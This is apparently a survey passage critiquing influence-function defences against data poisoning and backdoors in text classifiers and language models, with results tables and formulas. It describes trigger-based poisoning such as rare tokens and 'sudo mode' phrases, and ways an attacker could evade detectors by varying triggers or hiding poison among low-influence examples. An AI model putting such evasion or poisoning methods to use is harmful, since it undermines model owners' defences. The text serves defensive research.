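In *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) measure how training examples affect each other, without using test inputs. Let $F(z_2,\theta)$ be the model's score for the label of training example $z_2$. The influence of another training example $z_1$ on this score is the usual influence function with $F$ in place of the test loss. A large positive value means that giving $z_1$ more weight would make the model more confident of the label of $z_2$.

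Sun and colleagues expect these values to be high between poisoned examples, because training on each one strengthens the same link between a trigger and a label. A linear model shows why this is plausible. If a trigger word occurs in 100 training reviews and "good" occurs in 10,000, each of the 100 affects the trigger's weight far more than each of the 10,000 affects the weight of "good". By the same reasoning, the poisoned group should stand out less as the attacker adds more poisoned examples.

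Triggers in text are often single words, so Sun and colleagues use a word-level variant. For each word $w$ in $z_2$, with embedding $e_w$, they replace the label's score with its gradient with respect to that embedding:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_1,w) = -\big(\nabla_\theta\nabla_{e_w}F(z_2,\hat\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_1,\hat\theta)$$

The result is a list of numbers as long as the embedding, and its magnitude (the square root of the sum of squares) is the influence of $z_1$ on the word. The influence of $z_1$ on $z_2$ is the largest of these magnitudes across the words in $z_2$. The calculation resembles the influence on a saliency score that Meng and colleagues used, but taking the magnitude discards the sign, so an example that makes the model rely less on a word counts as much as one that makes it rely more. The variant also treats $z_1$ as a whole, so it doesn't show which words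 in $z_1$ had the effect.

In the resulting graph, each training example is a node, and every pair of examples is joined by an edge whose weight is the average of their influences on each other. The defence searches for the group of examples with the highest average edge weight. If the group's size were not fixed, the result would always be the pair with the heaviest edge, so Sun and colleagues assume that the defender knows how many examples are poisoned.

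Finding the best group of a given size exactly is infeasible, so the method uses two approximate searches. The greedy search starts from the heaviest edge and keeps adding the example that gives the highest average. The agglomerative search starts with each example as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the highest average. If the final group is too large, it drops the examples that contribute least.

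Sun and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for BERT, applied each defence, and retrained on what was left. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded on SST-2, in per cent. ONION looks for words whose removal makes a sentence easier to predict. "Cosine influence" is an earlier version of Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, and the last column shows results for the agglomerative search.

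| How the attacker marks a text | No defence | ONION | Cosine influence | Influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a rare token such as "cf" | 98.6 | 8.2 | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Repeat a random word | 97.0 | 14.2 | 46.9 | 6.6 |
| Delete a random word | 98.5 | 13.8 | 35.4 | 8.4 |
| Swap a random word for a synonym | 98.4 | 96.5 | 68.1 | 16.7 |
| Rewrite in a fixed sentence structure | 97.7 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 14.6 |

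ONION works well when the mark makes a sentence odd but is nearly useless against synonyms and rewritten sentences. The influence graph greatly reduced the success of all five attacks. Results on AG News were similar, with 2.8% to 18.4% of attacks still succeeding, although ONION did slightly better there against repeated words.

These figures are impressive, but it is hard to understand how a model can recognise a missing word or a random synonym in 98% of cases, almost as reliably as it recognises "cf". The results also omit accuracy on ordinary text. In the image experiments, Sun and colleagues deleted 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned, so at least a third of the deleted examples were clean.

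The defence weakened only slightly as the poisoned share rose from 1% to 20%. Against rewritten sentences, the attack's remaining success rate rose from 15.5% to 19.9%, while with cosine influence it rose from 39.0% to 75.2%. (The paper labels these figures SST-2, but the figure for a 10% share matches its AG News result.) Using three trigger words per sentence instead of one raised the rate from 4.5% to 12.6%.

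Using different triggers in different examples may be a better way to evade such methods, because the poisoned examples would then form several separate groups. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested ordinary influence functions on instructions poisoned with phrases such as "sudo mode". The functions detected the poisoned examples well when there was one trigger but became much less accurate as the number of triggers grew. Ranking examples by the similarity of their internal representations remained more accurate.

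Sun and colleagues name the search as their main limitation because its running time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Computing the edges may be an even bigger obstacle. The 120,000 training articles of AG News form 14.4 billion ordered pairs, and the word-level formula requires at least one gradient for each pair, as many as 40,000 fine-tuning runs of three passes each. Using only the last few layers would make each gradient faster to compute but would not reduce the number of pairs.

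### Comparing influence before and after a change to the test input

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single test input that the attack is known to have affected. Ranking training examples by their plain EK-FAC influence on that input was too imprecise. On CIFAR-10, with a small patch as the trigger, the ranking flagged 67% of the 500 poisoned images, but only 2.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Deleting every flagged image would have removed about 12,000 of the 50,000 training images and still left a third of the poisoned ones.

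Their method therefore measures how influence changes when the test input changes. A transformation $g_j$ blurs, rotates or recolours the image and gives it a random label in place of the predicted one. The score of training example $z$ is

$$\Delta_j(z) = \mathcal{I}\big(z, g_j(z_{\text{test}})\big) - \mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})$$

For poisoned examples, this value was negative under every transformation. For clean ones, it was usually close to zero or varied in sign. The method flags a training example if nearly all the transformations lower its influence by more than a set threshold. (By the printed formula, the change for poison should be positive, so the software presumably uses the opposite sign convention.)

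In the CIFAR-10 test with the patch, this raised the share of poisoned images found to 99.1% and the share of flagged images that were poisoned to 17.6%. The owner would delete about 2,800 images instead of 12,000. Deleting the flagged images and retraining brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, compared with three of the six for plain EK-FAC.

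For one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the influence method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but the attack depended on them. Deleting them and retraining ended the attack, while deleting the other 80.6% instead left its success rate at 100%.

Li and colleagues did not test text, and part of the method would not help with a two-label classifier. Suppose we change only the label, from the predicted $\hat y$ to $y'$. The difference between the two losses is

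$$L(x,y') - L(x,\hat y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}$$

so $\Delta_j$ is the influence on this log-ratio. With ten labels, the new score can rank the training examples differently from plain influence. With two, the gradient of the log-ratio is the gradient of the original loss multiplied by $-1/q$, where $q$ is the probability of the other label. Every training example's score changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. For a spam filter or a classifier of film reviews, any improvement would have to come from changing the text, for example by paraphrasing it or leaving out words.

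In another experiment, they started from a known poisoned training image instead of an affected test image. On CIFAR-10, the method found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked. On CIFAR-100, it found 84.0%, and the attack failed. They argue that poisoned examples depend on each other less than the affected prediction depends on all of them together. If so, the links in Sun and colleagues' influence graph may be weak for some attacks, particularly clean-label ones like this.

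### Filtering summaries and unlearning the poison

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) defend summarisation models against the kind of attack they studied earlier, where the attacker replaces training summaries with ones that reverse the sentiment or add toxic remarks. They also design new attacks that change a single fact or introduce a social stereotype.

The defender first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then uses DataInf, an approximation that simplifies the curvature layer by layer, to estimate each training pair's average influence on 1,000 clean validation documents. The defender selects the 20% of pairs with the largest influence in either direction and uses separate programs to check each summary for reversed sentiment, toxicity, factual errors and bias. The defender treats any pair that fails a check as poisoned.

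With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack, compared with 20% expected by chance. In a comparable test on biased instructions about Joe Biden, *f-INE* (2025), a method that allows for random variation between training runs, placed over 60% of the poison in its top 20%, compared with 44% for an existing method.

After the second stage, 86% to 96% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. The paper also reports finding 84% to 94% of all the poison, which conflicts with its first-stage results. For BART with reversed sentiment, it reports finding 93%, but only 86% of the poison reached the second stage, so the overall share found can't exceed 86%. If the 93% is measured only against the poison that reached the second stage, the overall figure is about 80%.

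Much of the detection depends on the second stage, because even in the best case fewer than half of the pairs that reach it are poisoned. Running the same checks on all the summaries would take little computation and could find poison that the influence filter misses, though it would probably raise more false alarms. The paper's main comparisons don't include this simpler defence, so they don't show how much the influence filter adds.

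To remove the effect of the flagged pairs, Thota and Nilizadeh reverse the usual training step and move the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on those pairs:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\sum_{z \in B_t}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is a batch of flagged pairs and $\alpha$ is a small step size. They stop if summaries of clean documents get noticeably worse. This removed about 85% of the unwanted behaviour, averaged over nine models and six datasets, with almost no loss of quality on a standard measure. It also largely reversed the models' tendency to copy sentences from the documents, a side effect of the poisoning.

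Deleting the flagged pairs and retraining removed all the unwanted behaviour. In the paper's comparison, this took 18 minutes, while unlearning took 14. Both also require another 14 minutes for the influence calculation. Retraining looks like the better choice at that size. For the larger models, retraining took several hours and unlearning about 8 minutes, so unlearning makes more sense there, but it depends on accurate flags. In their image experiments, Li and colleagues found that an unlearning method based on the same reversed step lost accuracy when many flagged examples were clean, while retraining was much less sensitive to such mistakes.

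### What the defender needs, and attackers who know the defence

All of the defences in the table below require access to the training data or control over training. The influence methods also need the trained model.

| Defence | What it scores | What else the defender needs | Tested on an attacker who knows of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Nothing | A rule for when to stop | No |
| Perplexity | Whole examples | A language model and people to inspect the results | No |
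| Embedding distance | Whole examples | Misclassified inputs with the trigger, and people to inspect the results | No |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | Whole examples | Saved checkpoints and a set of inputs to examine | Yes |
| Influence graph | Whole examples, through the words they affect | The number of poisoned examples | No |
| Δ-Influence | Whole examples (images only) | One affected test input and data for setting thresholds | No |
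| Summarisation defence | Document–summary pairs | Clean validation documents and a check for each kind of attack | Yes |

None of these is designed to identify the trigger word. *SCOUT* (2025) does score words, but without influence functions. It trains a temporary model and combines each word's saliency across the training examples that carry the label the attacker wants. Words with unusually high totals are suspected triggers, and the owner removes the examples that contain them. This method could not identify a trigger that never occurs in the training text, as in the concealed attack by Wallace and colleagues.

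Hammoudeh and Lowd tested an attacker who optimised the poison to evade their method, and they report that the defence still worked. Thota and Nilizadeh tried a simpler strategy, in which a third of the poisoned pairs had high influence, a third medium and a third low. The share of poison found fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Even 73.8% seems too high, because one would expect a filter that keeps only the most influential 20% to miss all the low-influence poison and most of the medium. Thota and Nilizadeh still report that unlearning removed 89.2% of the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because low-influence poison does little harm.

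They also suggest that a defender with no clean data could use the low-influence pairs as a clean validation set. An attacker who knew this could place poison among those pairs.

Some of the untested defences have fairly obvious weaknesses. A perplexity check would probably miss poison written in fluent English, such as the edited sentences in the clean-label attack by Gan and colleagues. The influence graph depends on a pattern that the poisoned examples share, so an attacker could try to vary it.

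### Detecting altered inputs

Influence can also help against evasion attacks, which alter the input and leave the training data clean. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) proposes a way to detect altered images by comparing the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the test image with those that influence functions rank as most helpful to its prediction. The two sets overlap considerably for an ordinary image, but the helpful examples tend to lie further away when the image has been altered.

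*What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (Tonni and Dras, 2023) adapts this to BERT. For each text, the method selects the most helpful and most harmful training examples, then records each one's distance from the text and its rank among the text's neighbours. A logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether someone has altered the text. The method scores whole training examples and does not identify the altered words.

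They tested two kinds of alteration that changed BERT's prediction. One introduced misspellings, such as "appr0priate", and the other replaced words with synonyms. Half the texts in each test were unaltered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the detectors' accuracy, in per cent, on IMDB and on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

| Detector | IMDB, misspellings | IMDB, synonyms | Sentence pairs, misspellings | Sentence pairs, synonyms |
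|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence and neighbours | 100.0 | 89.9 | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| Distance from typical texts of each class | 91.7 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Repairing suspicious words (DISP) | 89.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 61.4 |
| Voting over random synonyms (RSV) | – | 88.8 | – | 60.5 |
| Estimated contributions of words (SHAP) | 81.2 | 76.4 | 61.4 | 69.7 |

The influence detector came first in three of the four tests and was just behind DISP in the fourth, although DISP had more training data. The perfect score on misspellings is less useful than it looks, because an ordinary spelling checker would presumably catch many of them. On IMDB synonyms, the influence detector beat voting by only about one percentage point.

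Tonni and Dras also tested whether influential training examples or nearest neighbours better distinguished original texts from altered ones. For each of 1,000 texts, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could separate the training examples selected for the original from those selected for the altered copy. For IMDB texts altered with synonyms, accuracy was 78% using influential examples and 56% using nearest neighbours. For sentence pairs altered with synonyms, both were about 56%, so the detector had to rely on the two sets combined.

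Part of this signal may come from the changed prediction. The most helpful examples for a prediction will mostly be reviews with the same label, so the sets for the original and altered texts should differ whenever the prediction changes. The tests also used only originals that BERT classified correctly and altered copies that it misclassified. A detector that recognised BERT's mistakes could therefore have scored well, but it would also raise false alarms on the 7% of untouched IMDB reviews that BERT gets wrong.

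False alarms matter because real attacks are probably rare. If one text in 1,000 is altered and the detector correctly classifies 90% of both altered and unaltered texts, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each altered text it catches.

The influence calculation is also slow, which Cohen and colleagues saw as an obstacle to using their method in practice. Tonni and Dras limited their experiments to 10,000 texts for this reason. On an older graphics card, Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed five minutes per sentence for influence estimates, and at that speed 10,000 texts would take about 35 days. A known shortcut computes influence only for a text's nearest neighbours, but the detector can't use it because it has to find influential examples that are not neighbours. For film reviews, voting over synonyms is nearly as accurate against synonym attacks and takes far less computation, because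 it needs only ordinary predictions for a handful of reworded copies.

The defender also needs altered texts to train the detector, so they must anticipate the attack. Tonni and Dras did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could generate many synonym swaps that fool the classifier and submit one whose most helpful training examples happen to be close neighbours.

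## Can the estimates show which training words mislead a classifier, and repair it?

A classifier can learn misleading patterns even from text that nobody has tampered with. For example, some IMDB reviewers include a rating such as "8/10", and a model can learn to rely on the rating instead of the rest of the review. Researchers call such a pattern an artefact, meaning a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in the task the model is supposed to learn. If the model's owner knew which training words caused it to learn an artefact, they could try to correct those words.

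### From influential examples to influential words

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, built several versions of training-feature attribution for this purpose. Each first selects training examples that matter for a given test text, using either similarity retrieval or relative influence. Relative influence is a variant of influence functions that gives less weight to examples with a large effect on the whole model. To save computation, the influence estimates use only BERT's last layer.

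The next step is to score the words in the chosen examples. If $S(z, z_{\text{test}})$ is the influence or similarity score of training example $z$, and word $t$ has an embedding $e_t$ of $d$ numbers, the simplest word score is the average gradient

$$a_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\partial S(z, z_{\text{test}})}{\partial e_{t,j}}$$

A second version uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual text.

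A single review is weak evidence, so the last step combines results across reviews. For an artefact made up of single words, the method takes the top and bottom 10% of training examples, picks the highest-scoring word in each, and lists the words that come up most often. An alternative, the discriminator, doesn't use the word scores. It trains a small logistic regression to tell the most influential examples from the least influential by the words they contain, then lists the words with the largest weights. If the artefact is a broader pattern, a person looks at the training examples with the high-scoring words highlighted. The owner then edits some validation texts to check whether the suspected pattern changes the predictions.

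When $S$ is an influence score, $a_t$ is a form of perturbation influence, which can mispredict the effect of deleting a word. In the third review of the two-word model, the gradient is −2/3 for "good" and 1/3 for "plot", while the word-erasure scores are 2 and 1. The gradient has the wrong sign for "good", but both measures are twice as large in magnitude for "good" as for "plot". A gradient may therefore help identify which words to examine, even when it can't predict the effect of editing them.

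### Two known artefacts

For the first test, Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and chose 100 test reviews that contained a numerical rating. Deleting the rating changed the predicted label for 9% of these reviews. Reversing it, so that 1 became 9, changed the label for 34%, and replacing it with the most extreme opposite rating changed the label for 38%. The model clearly used the ratings, though most labels stayed the same even when the rating was reversed.

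The second test concerned models that predict that one sentence follows from another merely because their words overlap. HANS, a test set built to expose this error, contains pairs like "The banker is in a tall building" and "the banker is tall". Every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting words in the test pair cannot reveal that the model relies on shared words. Training pairs do contain unshared words, so the researchers checked whether the top-scoring training word was a shared one.

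The table gives the success rates in per cent. For IMDB, a method succeeds on a review if its top five words include a number from 1 to 10.

| Method | IMDB ratings | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Gradients on the test text | 64.0 | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test text | 78.0 | – |
| Relative influence without word scores | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Similarity + gradients | 84.0 | 71.6 |
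| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| Similarity + discriminator | 99.0 | – |
| Relative influence + gradients | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| Relative influence + discriminator | 48.0 | – |

The best combinations found the ratings almost every time. But the six versions' success rates ranged from 48% to 99%, and two did worse than integrated gradients applied to the test text alone. An owner looking for an unknown artefact could not tell which version to trust.

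Similarity did as well as influence on the ratings and about twice as well on the shared words. On the shared-word task, adding word scores to relative influence raised the rate only from 32% to about 39%, so most of the improvement over random words came from the choice of examples. Influence functions don't seem essential here, since it may be enough to find training examples that resemble the misclassified text and then use some method to pick out the words.

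Even the most extreme rating reversal changed only 38% of the predictions, so the 99% success rate doesn't mean that ratings decided 99% of them. Reversing a rating lowered the model's confidence in other cases, so ratings may have contributed to many predictions without deciding them. The method does not show which predictions the rating decided.

### New artefacts in tweets and questions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then looked for artefacts that nobody had reported. They trained a model to label tweets as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic, and examined the tweets it got wrong. After they excluded words on a list of hateful terms, the top training words were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check these, they masked each word in the test tweets that contained it. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions, "you" 13.6%, "@" 10.5% and "!" 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a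 random word.

The punctuation marks are convincing artefacts. "White" and "trash" are less convincing, because together they form an insult, which may be a valid signal for the classifier to use. The simpler method of highlighting words in the misclassified tweets also picked out "@", other punctuation and "you". The researchers saw no pattern when they read whole influential tweets.

With BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, reading whole training examples was enough to find a weakness. For questions like "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training questions had the same form, "Is X the same as Y?". The researchers reworded such test questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer. The model changed its answer only 23% of the time, and it changed 10% of its answers even when the rewording kept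 the meaning. The researchers say this weakness isn't strictly an artefact, because the form of the question isn't associated with a particular answer.

### Can people find the problem?

The researchers also planted artefacts in IMDB and asked nine graduate students to find them. For example, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic", into positive training reviews, so that the word predicted the label. In the test reviews, the same words appeared under both labels, and the model made mistakes. Each student did three tasks, with a different kind of artefact and a different explanation method in each, and could try new inputs on the model.

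| What the students saw | Artefacts identified | Inputs tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Important words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Important words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw whole training reviews mostly gave up early, which supports the idea that a list of examples explains little. The gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is weaker evidence, since only nine people took part and they spent more time and tried more inputs with the combined method.

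### One error, traced to "best"

Meng and colleagues traced the misread idiom "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" to training sentences that use "best" as praise. But one of the top five sentences they list begins "the best way to describe it is as a cross between" and goes on to name two films. The training data therefore contained almost the same idiom, probably in a sentence labelled positive. If so, the model had also learned from at least one example to associate the idiom itself with a good review.

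An owner could start by looking at that sentence. Meng and colleagues did not test whether editing any of the five sentences and retraining would remove the error.

Meng and colleagues also compared BERT with an older network on the review "i loved it!". One of the older network's top five training sentences contained "an ideal love story", where "love" names a genre. BERT's top five included no such mismatch. They offer this as an explanation for BERT's better accuracy, but one short review is too little evidence to support it.

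### When the clue is absent from the test input

Tracing a prediction to training features should be most useful when the misleading feature is absent from the test input. The rating test could not show this, because every test review contained a rating. Bacha and George tested this case with photographs. They put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep but not in the pictures of cows. The network learned to rely on the square, and it often mistook sheep without one for cows. A standard method that highlights parts of the test picture highlighted the sheep, since there was no square in the picture, while their map of an influential training picture highlighted the square.

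They also tested the maps by keeping only the highest-scoring 20% of a training picture's pixels, blanking out the rest, and taking one training step on the result. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. One step is far from full retraining, but nobody seems to have run even this check for words in a text classifier.

The method by Pezeshkpour and colleagues has a more basic limitation, which they call its biggest caveat. It needs validation examples on which the artefact misleads the classifier. In both of their tests of known artefacts, they picked test examples that contained the pattern. A classifier's owner with an ordinary validation set may find few errors to trace.

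*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this requirement and uses no influence estimates. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers use statistical tests to keep the patterns that are associated with a label. Another language model then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction changes. For sentence pairs, this confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including the shared-word habit.

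In the SST-2 and IMDB sentiment datasets, they found no pattern that the classifier exploited. This seems to conflict with the ratings result. One likely reason is that their test removes a pattern, and removing a rating is a milder test than reversing it. Removal changed only 9% of predictions, even in reviews chosen because they contained a rating.

### Correcting labels and adding edited reviews

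The simplest repair is to correct wrong labels. Koh and Liang reversed the labels of 10% of 4,147 training emails for a spam filter, then simulated a person who checks emails in order of priority and corrects the wrong ones. They ranked each email by its influence on itself, which estimates how much worse the model would fit the email if it had not trained on it. For logistic regression, with $q$ the probability of the wrong label, the size of this influence is

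$$q^2\, x^\top H^{-1} x$$

As in Cook's formula, one factor measures how badly the model fits the example and the other how unusual the example's input is. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first, which depends on $q$ alone. The ranking needs no test set, but it finds wrong labels rather than misleading words, and an artefact can mislead a model even if every label is correct.

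Meng and colleagues tried to correct a classifier's reliance on the wrong words by running their synonym attack in reverse. For each misclassified example in a development set (labelled data kept out of training), they looked for word changes in training examples that would make the model rely more on the right words or less on the wrong ones. They allowed antonyms as well as synonyms, since a repair doesn't have to be inconspicuous. They then added the edited copies to the original training data and retrained the model.

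Test accuracy on IMDB and AG News rose by about one percentage point at best, with four edited copies per error. With many more copies, the model overfitted the development set and test accuracy dropped sharply. (The paper says both that accuracy kept rising up to eight copies and that four was best.)

A one-point gain in accuracy on IMDB would be worthwhile, since it would remove about 15% of the remaining errors. But the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen synonym swaps, and adding reworded copies of training text can improve a classifier regardless of which words are swapped. Substituting antonyms is also a concern because the edited copy keeps the original label, which may no longer fit.

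With one edit per test review, the attack reportedly cut accuracy on IMDB by 25 points, while the same search raised accuracy by one point when used for repair. A classifier that is already 93% accurate has less room to improve than to get worse. The attack also tailored its edits to the reviews on which the researchers measured accuracy, while the repair had to work on new ones.

### Adding helpful noise

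Van, Carey and Wu (2023), in *HINT*, repair the training inputs while training is under way. Their target is poisoning, and the owner needs some clean validation data. After a few passes through the training data, the method selects the half of the examples with the largest influence on the validation loss in either direction. It then changes each selected input $x$ by a small amount $\delta$, updated at a few points during training:

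$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \gamma\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert}}(z, D_{\text{val}})$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the step size, and a fixed limit keeps the change to each pixel small. Perturbation influence gives the direction that would raise the validation loss, so the minus sign moves the input the opposite way to lower it. This reverses Koh and Liang's attack on photographs and uses the owner's whole validation set in place of one target.

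Van and colleagues tested HINT only on images. When a mixture of four attacks had poisoned every training picture in CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.6% without a defence, 90.8% with HINT and 89.4% with the best alternative. On handwritten digits, the figures were 74.6%, 88.9% and 80.6%. With no attack, HINT lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.4 points on the digits. They also ran 20 attacks that each targeted a single image. Nineteen succeeded without a defence, three with HINT and six with the next best method.

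Selecting images by influence added little. With 60% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, changing a quarter of the training images gave 92.1% accuracy and changing all of them gave 91.7%. Van and colleagues did not report a run with random noise of the same size, so it is hard to say how much the direction of the changes matters. They left attacks with triggers for later work.

It is unclear whether this could work for text. An attacker has to supply actual words, but an owner controls the training program and could add the noise to the embeddings. The poison would still consist of whole words, though, and a small shift in an embedding might not cancel a word's effect.

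### Suppressing single words in a language model

The most developed repair for text applies to language models. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop a model from learning to write toxic text. Their first approach was to train Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on a billion tokens of web text, use EK-FAC to find the documents that most influenced toxic output, remove them and train again. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most a tenth. Removing half reduced it by a third but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 21%.

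One reason is that influential documents consist mostly of harmless words. Coalson and colleagues therefore score each token separately. Let $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ be the average gradient of the log-probability of toxic continuations, $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ the same for harmless ones, and $L_j$ the loss on training token $j$. The score is

$$S_j = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_j$$

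Subtracting $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ keeps common words such as "the" from scoring highly just because they help with all text. The printed formula lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since without it the method would pick the tokens that reduce toxicity. The method favours documents with many high-scoring tokens, adds the tokens on either side of each chosen one, and stops once it has selected 2% of the training data.

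The tokens in this set $T$ stay in the text, but training now discourages the model from predicting them. With $p_j$ for the probability of token $j$, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

If $\lambda = 0$, the model isn't trained to predict the chosen tokens, though it still reads them as context. If $\lambda = 1$, it learns to avoid them. The table shows how many prompts led a 410-million-parameter model to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, according to the Detoxify classifier.

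| Treatment of the training data | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.8 |
| Replace texts that contain listed words | 42.4% | 20.6 |
| Replace texts that Detoxify rates as toxic | 33.4% | 20.6 |
| Ignore the influential tokens ($\lambda = 0$) | 26% | 20.8 |
| Penalise the influential tokens ($\lambda = 1$) | 8.5% | 21.9 |

Across four models trained from scratch, the penalty reduced the rate from 56–59% to 5–9%. Perplexity rose more for the larger models, from 17.8 to 23.0 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. Applying the penalty while continuing to train an existing model worked nearly as well, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. Scores from the smallest model also worked for larger ones, which saves time. Scoring a billion tokens on one graphics card took 145 hours with the Llama model, but 7.5 hours with the smallest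 model and some other shortcuts.

The reduction is large, but some of it may come from measuring toxicity with Detoxify, which was also used to select the toxic examples that define $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$. The toxicity rate of a billion-parameter model fell from 56% to 23% when measured with a different classifier, trained to detect subtler insults and stereotypes.

The result also depends heavily on the settings. For the 410-million-parameter model, the rate was 43% without the neighbouring tokens, 9% with one on each side and 45% with two. Neighbours count towards the 2% limit, so including more of them leaves room for fewer toxic tokens. With $\lambda$ above 1, training broke down and the model repeated itself endlessly. The second sum in the loss may be the cause, because $\log p$ has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce the loss by making a penalised token less likely.

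The drop from 26% to 8.5% shows that penalising tokens works much better than ignoring them. But Coalson and colleagues don't report a comparison with penalising tokens from a simple word list, so we can't tell whether influence functions are needed to choose the tokens.

An owner can't apply this loss directly to a review classifier, because it does not predict the words. The nearest equivalent would be to blank out the misleading words in the training reviews.

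### Removing, reweighting or editing

For a two-label top layer, reversing an example's label has a larger estimated effect than removing the example or doubling its weight. As before, an example has features $h$ and label $y = \pm 1$, the model gives the wrong label probability $q$, and the gradient of the loss is $-q\,y\,h$. Removing the example takes this gradient away and doubling its weight adds it a second time, so both estimated effects are proportional to $q$. Reversing the label changes the gradient to $(1-q)\,y\,h$, a change of $y\,h$ however well the model fitted the example. If the model gave the original label 95% probability, reversing it has 20 times the estimated effect of removing the example.

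Changing a word can also have a large effect if it makes the old label surprising. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that rewriting training responses changed a model's refusals when deleting or reweighting them did little. But a stronger change also does more damage if the estimates pick out the wrong examples. Giving false labels or misleading words to a few good reviews out of 25,000 does more harm than deleting them, which is nearly harmless.

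**Removal** works best when it is precise and thorough. *Bergson* (2026) describes a test with a 7-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned mostly on text related to biosecurity. The researchers used MAGIC, which carries a gradient through the whole training run, to score every training token by its effect on a biosecurity exam. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the exam loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%. This is direct evidence that token scores can pick out text that matters, though a list of biological terms might also have beaten random choice.

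Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from language models by filtering the pretraining data. They chose which tokens to filter with a trained classifier instead of influence estimates. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, and harmed other abilities less. For their largest models, filtering worsened performance on medical text about as much as training with 7,000 times less computing power would. Removal had much less effect in the toxicity experiments, perhaps because offensive language is spread thinly through ordinary web text and some always remains.

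Another option is to remove an example's effect from the trained model instead of changing the data. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, identify the training examples behind a failure and erase what the model learned from them. They report that this repaired models better than the methods they compared it with, and that the repairs carried over to new inputs.

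**Reweighting** keeps all the data. *FastIF* (2020) points out that a few extra training steps on influential examples approximate retraining with more weight on those examples. This would match retraining to first order if each step included the factor $H^{-1}$, which ordinary training leaves out. Schioppa and colleagues tried this on individual errors. Besides relabelling examples that supported a wrong prediction, they trained for at most 50 steps on the 50 examples that most opposed it, with their labels unchanged. On SST-2, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples. SST-2 has only two labels, so an example that opposes the wrong label will usually have the right one. On CIFAR-10, the method was ineffective because only 54% of the opposing examples had the label that the test image needed.

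Ravuru and Srivastava used reweighting to repair the specific artefacts they had confirmed, whereas neither of the experiments above targeted a particular word or pattern. They assembled a set of examples in which each pattern occurs equally often with every label, so that it doesn't help predict the label, and used that set to retrain the classifier's last layer. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.6 percentage points.

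**Editing** has the least evidence behind it for classifiers. The one-point gain that Meng and colleagues report is the only result here from changing words in training text to correct a classifier's errors, and it lacks a random control. The IMDB ratings would make a good test case. A classifier's owner could blank out the ratings, remove the reviews that contain them, or give more weight to reviews without them, then retrain and count how many predictions still change when someone reverses a rating.
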